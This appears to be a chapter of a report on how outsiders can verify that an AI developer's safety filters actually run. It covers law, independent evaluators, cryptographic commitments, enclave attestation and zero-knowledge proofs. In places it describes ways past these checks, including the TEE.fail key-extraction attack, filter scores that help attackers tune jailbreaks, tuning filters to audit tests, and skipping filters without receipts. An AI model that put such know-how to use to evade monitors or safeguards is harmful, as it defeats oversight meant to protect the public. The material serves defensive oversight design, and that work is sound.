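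SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the ban would not cover a misleading claim about a spam filter.

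California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework, which it wrote alongside its voluntary policy, contains nothing binding on internal deployments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the state would have little to enforce on internal deployments, where outsiders have the least evidence. A federal law could also replace some of these state rules, as a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have done.

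The FTC, by contrast, asks whether a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Subpoenas don't show that either company did anything wrong. But the FTC's power may prove the most useful in the table for checking hidden safeguards, because a company that says it uses stored conversations only for safety, and then uses them for something else, has made a false promise to its customers. Much of what the FTC collects will stay confidential unless it brings a case.

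The US executive order of June 2, 2026 differs from these laws because a president's order directs federal agencies and binds a private company only where a statute or contract already gives the government that power. Anyone who says the order imposes a duty on AI companies should therefore be able to name the statute or contract. Ten days after the order, the government used such a power under export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5.

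### Government access before release

Government testing before release began in the US with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 with the body now called CAISI. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after their public release. Government testers can bring classified knowledge that private reviewers lack, as the nuclear agency did when it helped Anthropic with its classifier. But they may also have political reasons to be harsh or lenient, and outsiders usually see only what the government and the company choose to publish.

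Testing just before a launch leaves little time. METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5 on June 9, the day Anthropic released the model. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic also gave METR a small amount of extra information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information. A government that received access the week before a launch would have the same difficulty, unless it could delay the launch.

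In September, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge makes it embarrassing for a company to refuse an audit, but doesn't by itself give an auditor the right to see any particular log.

### What an employee can report

An engineer may already know that a filter is off when an auditor has not thought to ask about it. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee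 who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

This protection would have been limited in the cases described in earlier chapters. Hardly any of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's contractor platforms would count as such employees, though any of them might have noticed that the model answered dangerous questions. An Anthropic employee who objected to the silent restriction on AI research would also have had a weak claim, because worse answers about machine learning don't endanger public safety. SB 53 itself also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

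EU rules protect more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and suppliers' workers as well as employees. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, such as when an earlier report led to no action. The AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. A worker at a data-labelling firm in Europe may therefore have better protection than one in California who saw the same missing filter.

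An employee who reports a gap in a safeguard should rely only on evidence they may lawfully hold, such as dates, the name of the setting and the route affected. An investigator can use these details to request the logs. Copying customers' conversations or a working jailbreak would create another danger and could weaken the employee's legal position.

### Whether the reviewer can be independent

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with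 such close ties to a client might have to withdraw.

METR's published work is the best evidence that it hasn't been captured by the companies it reviews. It has criticised Anthropic's evidence, survey and monitoring, and told readers when redactions removed most of what mattered. A captured reviewer would probably have been kinder. But METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so nobody can rule out that it softens some judgements or avoids some questions.

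The terms have improved since the October review. Anthropic now gives METR staff access similar to an employee's, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Several evaluators are harder to influence than one if each can see enough to contradict the others. EconoTimes also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

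A review describes a system at one point in time, and the company can change a filter the next morning. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production system, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Evaluators who stay on site can check such fixes and notice a new exemption flag, but they may grow close to the people they are supposed to judge. Rotating them, as accountants do, would reduce that risk, though some knowledge would be lost.

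The shortage of staff is harder to fix. METR's autumn assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January and was seeking $13 million to support 14 staff. The companies under review have far more staff and money, and they compete with reviewers for the same specialists. Until that changes, a small team will learn more by thoroughly checking a few important claims, without telling the company in advance which ones, than by reading every safeguard document once.

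## Technical proof that a safeguard is running

A filter can change after it has been reviewed. Cryptography and secure hardware can help by linking an answer to a specific version of the filter, without a reviewer on site. Suppose again that a user asks about growing a virus, and that the filter scores each question between 0 and 1 and blocks those that reach a secret threshold.

### Commitments

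A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A company can therefore make what cryptographers call a commitment: it publishes a classifier's fingerprint today, keeps the classifier secret, and shows the classifier to an auditor next year. If the auditor calculates the same fingerprint, the classifier is the one the company had when it published the fingerprint.

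Short secrets need extra care. If the company hashed only its threshold, an attacker could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random number, r, and keeps it secret until the audit:

C = H(classifier, rules, threshold, r)

Here H is the hash function and C is the published fingerprint. Without r, nobody can test guesses about the threshold.

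Suppose the company publishes C on March 1 and the user asks about the virus on March 10. In April the auditor receives the classifier, the settings and r, recalculates C, and runs the saved question. The score is 0.41, below the threshold of 0.62, so this classifier would have let the question through. But the commitment proves only that the company had this classifier on March 1, not that it used this or any other classifier on March 10. The company could also publish ten fingerprints and later open whichever suits it, so the rules must allow only one active version on each route.

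Commitments take almost no computation, and the software has been standard for decades. The main nuisance is that different chips can give slightly different scores for the same text, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies.

### Attestation

Some processors can seal off part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, so that the machine's operator can't normally read or alter what runs there. When software loads, the hardware hashes it. The hardware can then produce an attestation, which is a statement containing that hash, signed with a key that should never leave the hardware. Anyone can check the signature against a public key from the chipmaker or cloud company.

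In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that a filter had run. They put the filter inside a wrapper program that controls all of an AI agent's inputs and outputs. If the user asks about the virus, the wrapper runs the filter, gets the agent's answer, and hashes the question and answer together. The enclave signs that hash along with the hash of the wrapper. The user can then check that the signature is genuine, that the wrapper matches its published code, and that nobody has changed the text. The researchers tried altering the filter's code, the signed statement and the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts.

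Running in Amazon's enclaves made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Signing added about 100 milliseconds, and checking a signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one.

In the experiment, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, ran on another company's servers, and the wrapper called it over the internet. The signature proved that the wrapper had sent the text to a filtering service, but the user still had to trust that service to run the right model. To remove the need for that trust, the model itself has to run in secure hardware, which for a large model means a secure GPU.

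Measurements of how much security features slow GPUs vary a lot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that users waited 22% longer for the first token from one model and 28% longer from another. Total output fell by 15% and 17%. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the slower system's output.) *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested NVIDIA's newer B200 chips and measured a loss of 1% to 3% with a good configuration, but 30% to 40% with unmodified software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they didn't measure the overhead of attestation itself.

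In the B200 tests, the GPU calculated as fast as before, but encryption slowed its communication with the rest of the machine. Each piece of work sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a small test program, bundling a whole step's work together cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. A large AI company has the engineers to make such changes, so speed is no longer a strong reason to refuse attestation.

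Physical attacks are a more serious problem. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker must control the operating system's core and place a small device between a memory chip and its slot, which takes about three minutes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to memory encryption that produces the same scrambled text whenever the same data goes to the same address. Fixing it would require new hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it did not design the product to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position.

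Someone who extracts the signing key can sign statements about software that never ran. A bank that rents an enclave worries about a rogue technician, but a user checking an AI company's filter has to worry about the company itself, which may own the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users must trust both the hardware's maker and whoever guards it. An attestation is therefore more convincing when a different company runs the data centre, because the two companies would probably have to cooperate to fake it.

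### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple publishes the hash of every software release in a public log and can't remove an entry without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device automatically checks that a server's attested software appears in the log. It won't send data to a server that fails, and it encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.

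Researchers can inspect the software too. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools for running a release on a Mac and checking that the log is consistent. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so devices may trust software that outsiders haven't seen yet.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objects that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the system can guarantee to users. Apple has since addressed part of this objection. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes extending the system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. Attestation for the most sensitive components there depends on at least two independent vendors, and a public ledger lists the hardware. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over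 the summer. People still check the systems behind the proof, and Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains an Ernst & Young report on how Apple set up these servers during the year to April 2026.

Apple's system proves which software handled a request, so the same method could prove that that software included a filter. But Apple designed the system for privacy, and it deletes the request as soon as it has answered. A provider that copied the whole design would have no stored text for offline monitoring.

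Other companies have gone less far. Google had an external auditor validate the design of its Private AI Compute and plans further attestation for outsiders. For now, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's servers must match reference values Google keeps internally, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Anthropic published a design for attested servers in June 2025 but called it "just a sketch". Smaller companies already sell something closer to proof for each answer. Phala's *Google: Gemma 4 31B* (2026), a product page for an open model, lists a signed receipt with hashes among the evidence customers can check.

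### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can use mathematics in place of trust in a chip. The company writes the classifier's calculation as a very long list of equations, using whole numbers that start again from zero when they reach a large prime number, p. It then proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations, without revealing those values.

The checker can verify the calculation without repeating it, largely because of a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x + 5. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d points. If the company claims that two polynomials are identical and the checker tests them at a point chosen at random from p possible values, a false claim passes with probability at most d/p. For d = 1,000 and p close to 2⁶¹, that is less than one in two quadrillion. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*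 (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how repeated random challenges reduce a huge sum to a small check. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Adding random values to the proof hides the classifier's weights.

For the question about the virus, the company could prove that the classifier inside C gave the question a score below the threshold inside C, without revealing the score or the threshold. The user would have to trust the mathematics and the proving software, but not a chipmaker or data centre. The proof would cover only that statement, so it wouldn't show that the company acted on the classifier's result.

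Xia and colleagues collected reported costs, which come from different hardware and aren't directly comparable.

| What the system proves | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens through a model of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 41 to 59 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model | One A100 GPU | Just over 13 minutes |
| Text generated by a 270-million-parameter model | CPU server | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
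| Text generated by a 31-billion-parameter model | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second |

The top row comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a study of proofs about training, but its proving time is a reasonable guide for a small safety classifier. At 50 seconds per proof, proving 100 million exchanges a day would take about 58,000 GPUs running continuously. Proving a random one in 10,000 of those exchanges would take about six.

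Some older estimates of how long a proof takes are now too high. *DiFR* cites an extrapolation of 23 days for commitments, then 18 days for proving, for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That extrapolation multiplies the time for one pass by 2,000. But a company can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment, and newer systems prove the whole answer together.

The entry in the bottom row of the table would make the biggest difference. It comes from Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August. noze notes that the company hadn't named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't work out how hard it would be to forge a proof. Attestable also converts part of the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. A company that did this to its filter would have to deploy the converted version and measure the error rates again.

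A faster method checks only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, while a full zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. The faster method's proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof. Checking one path can also miss a change elsewhere in the network.

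Proving that a probe's small calculation was done correctly should take little computation, but the proof would cover only that calculation, on numbers the company supplied. To prove that those numbers came from the user's question, the company would also have to prove the main model's calculation up to the point where the probe takes its input.

### One combined design

Suppose a company produces 4 million answers an hour. It could combine the tools like this:

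1. The company publishes C for version 17 of its filter in a public log that it can't secretly edit. C covers the weights, rules, threshold and exemptions.
2. An auditor loads secret test prompts into an enclave, and the company loads the filter. The enclave signs the result together with C: for example, 93% of harmful prompts caught and 0.4% of harmless ones flagged.
3. For every answer, the enclave that ran the filter signs a receipt containing C, the time, a serial number, and a hash of the question and answer with a random number added.
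4. Each hour, the company hashes the receipts in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. It publishes this fingerprint, called the root, and the number of receipts.
5. The user's software checks that its receipt belongs under the root, which takes 22 hashes. The auditor compares the number of receipts with the number of answers billed, and picks a random sample for closer checks.

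If the company billed for 4,020,000 answers that hour, the auditor would know that 20,000, or 0.5%, had no receipt. The auditor and the users' software must also compare roots, because the company could show each of them a different one.

The test in the enclave follows *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The protocol hides the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the company, so the company can't train the model to pass them. A user can later receive a signed statement that links an answer to the audited model and its score. The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in an enclave and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and 12 cents on a GPU. The enclave slightly more than doubled the cost, and the rest of the roughly 48-fold difference from the GPU came from using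 ordinary processors. With secure GPUs, the researchers expected the overhead to fall to perhaps five times, and the later measurements on NVIDIA's chips suggest it could be much lower.

The closer checks could be reruns or zero-knowledge proofs. A rerun needs the original text, so for customers with zero data retention, the company would have to make a zero-knowledge proof before deleting the text. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) simulates a similar combination, with an attestation for every answer and zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample. The simulated system kept 99% of normal throughput and added about 7 cents per query. That is more than the 5.5 cents a 1,000-token answer from Claude Fable 5 cost at launch, so a provider would probably want to use a smaller sample.

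Checks by users are good at catching a company that tampers with many people's answers. If the company skipped the filter on 1,000 answers and independent software checked a random 1% of receipts, the chance of missing all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. But someone trying to build a weapon has no reason to report a missing receipt, so the totals matter more than users' checks for safeguards against misuse.

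### A valid receipt for a bad filter

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and only 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. A user could therefore hold a valid receipt for an exchange that the filter had misjudged. The system also needs an open-source filter so that users can check the code, but a dishonest developer can then practise jailbreaks on it. Keeping the filter secret prevents that, but then users can't judge its quality from the fingerprint unless they trust the auditor's test.

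Receipts also can't prove that all traffic went through the filter. The exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have had no receipts, and the published totals would still have looked normal because they count only receipts. Comparing receipts with bills might not have exposed the gap either, since a company may not bill its own vendors for access.

A hidden change to the answer could come with a valid receipt too. If Anthropic had used this design in June, the enclave would have signed for the code that weakened Fable 5's answers. An auditor could have found the restriction by reading the committed code, but a user would have seen nothing wrong. The outside verification that Forethought wants therefore requires a commitment that covers everything between the question and the answer, and someone to read the committed code.

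### Updates and secret thresholds

Every update to the filter changes C, so the previous audit no longer applies. Companies can repair a filter within days, so an audit that takes a month would often describe an old version. The auditor could leave an automatic test in the enclave that scores each new version before it goes live. The test prompts would have to change regularly, because a company that sees a score after every update can gradually tune its filter to the test.

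Urgent repairs shouldn't wait for an auditor, so the rules could let a company log a new version immediately and have it tested within a week. Old versions also need an expiry date, because otherwise a company could go back to a weaker filter that still has a genuine audit result.

The company can keep the threshold secret, but the threshold may differ between accounts, as it can for Anthropic's repeat offenders. The company could commit to the full list of thresholds and the rule for assigning them, then prove in zero knowledge that it had used a value from the list, without revealing which one to the user. To show that it had assigned the right threshold, it would need a further proof about the account's history or an auditor with access to the records.

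### Whether receipts would help attackers

Including the filter's score in a receipt would help attackers a lot, because they could see whether each rewording brought them closer to the threshold. A receipt showing only that version 17 ran adds little to what they already learn from getting an answer.

Disclosing details about a filter's stages is riskier. If a receipt listed both stages of a cascade like Anthropic's, an attacker who received a normal answer would still learn that the probe had found the prompt suspicious. The receipt should therefore cover the whole filter as one program and look the same whether or not the system flagged the exchange for later review.

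Attackers could also see from a change of fingerprint that the company had updated its filter, and so know when to test their jailbreaks again. The company could hide its updates by choosing a new random number every day, which would change C even if the filter stayed the same. The enclave would then have to sign a statement linking each new fingerprint to the audited version, and the auditor could check those links later.
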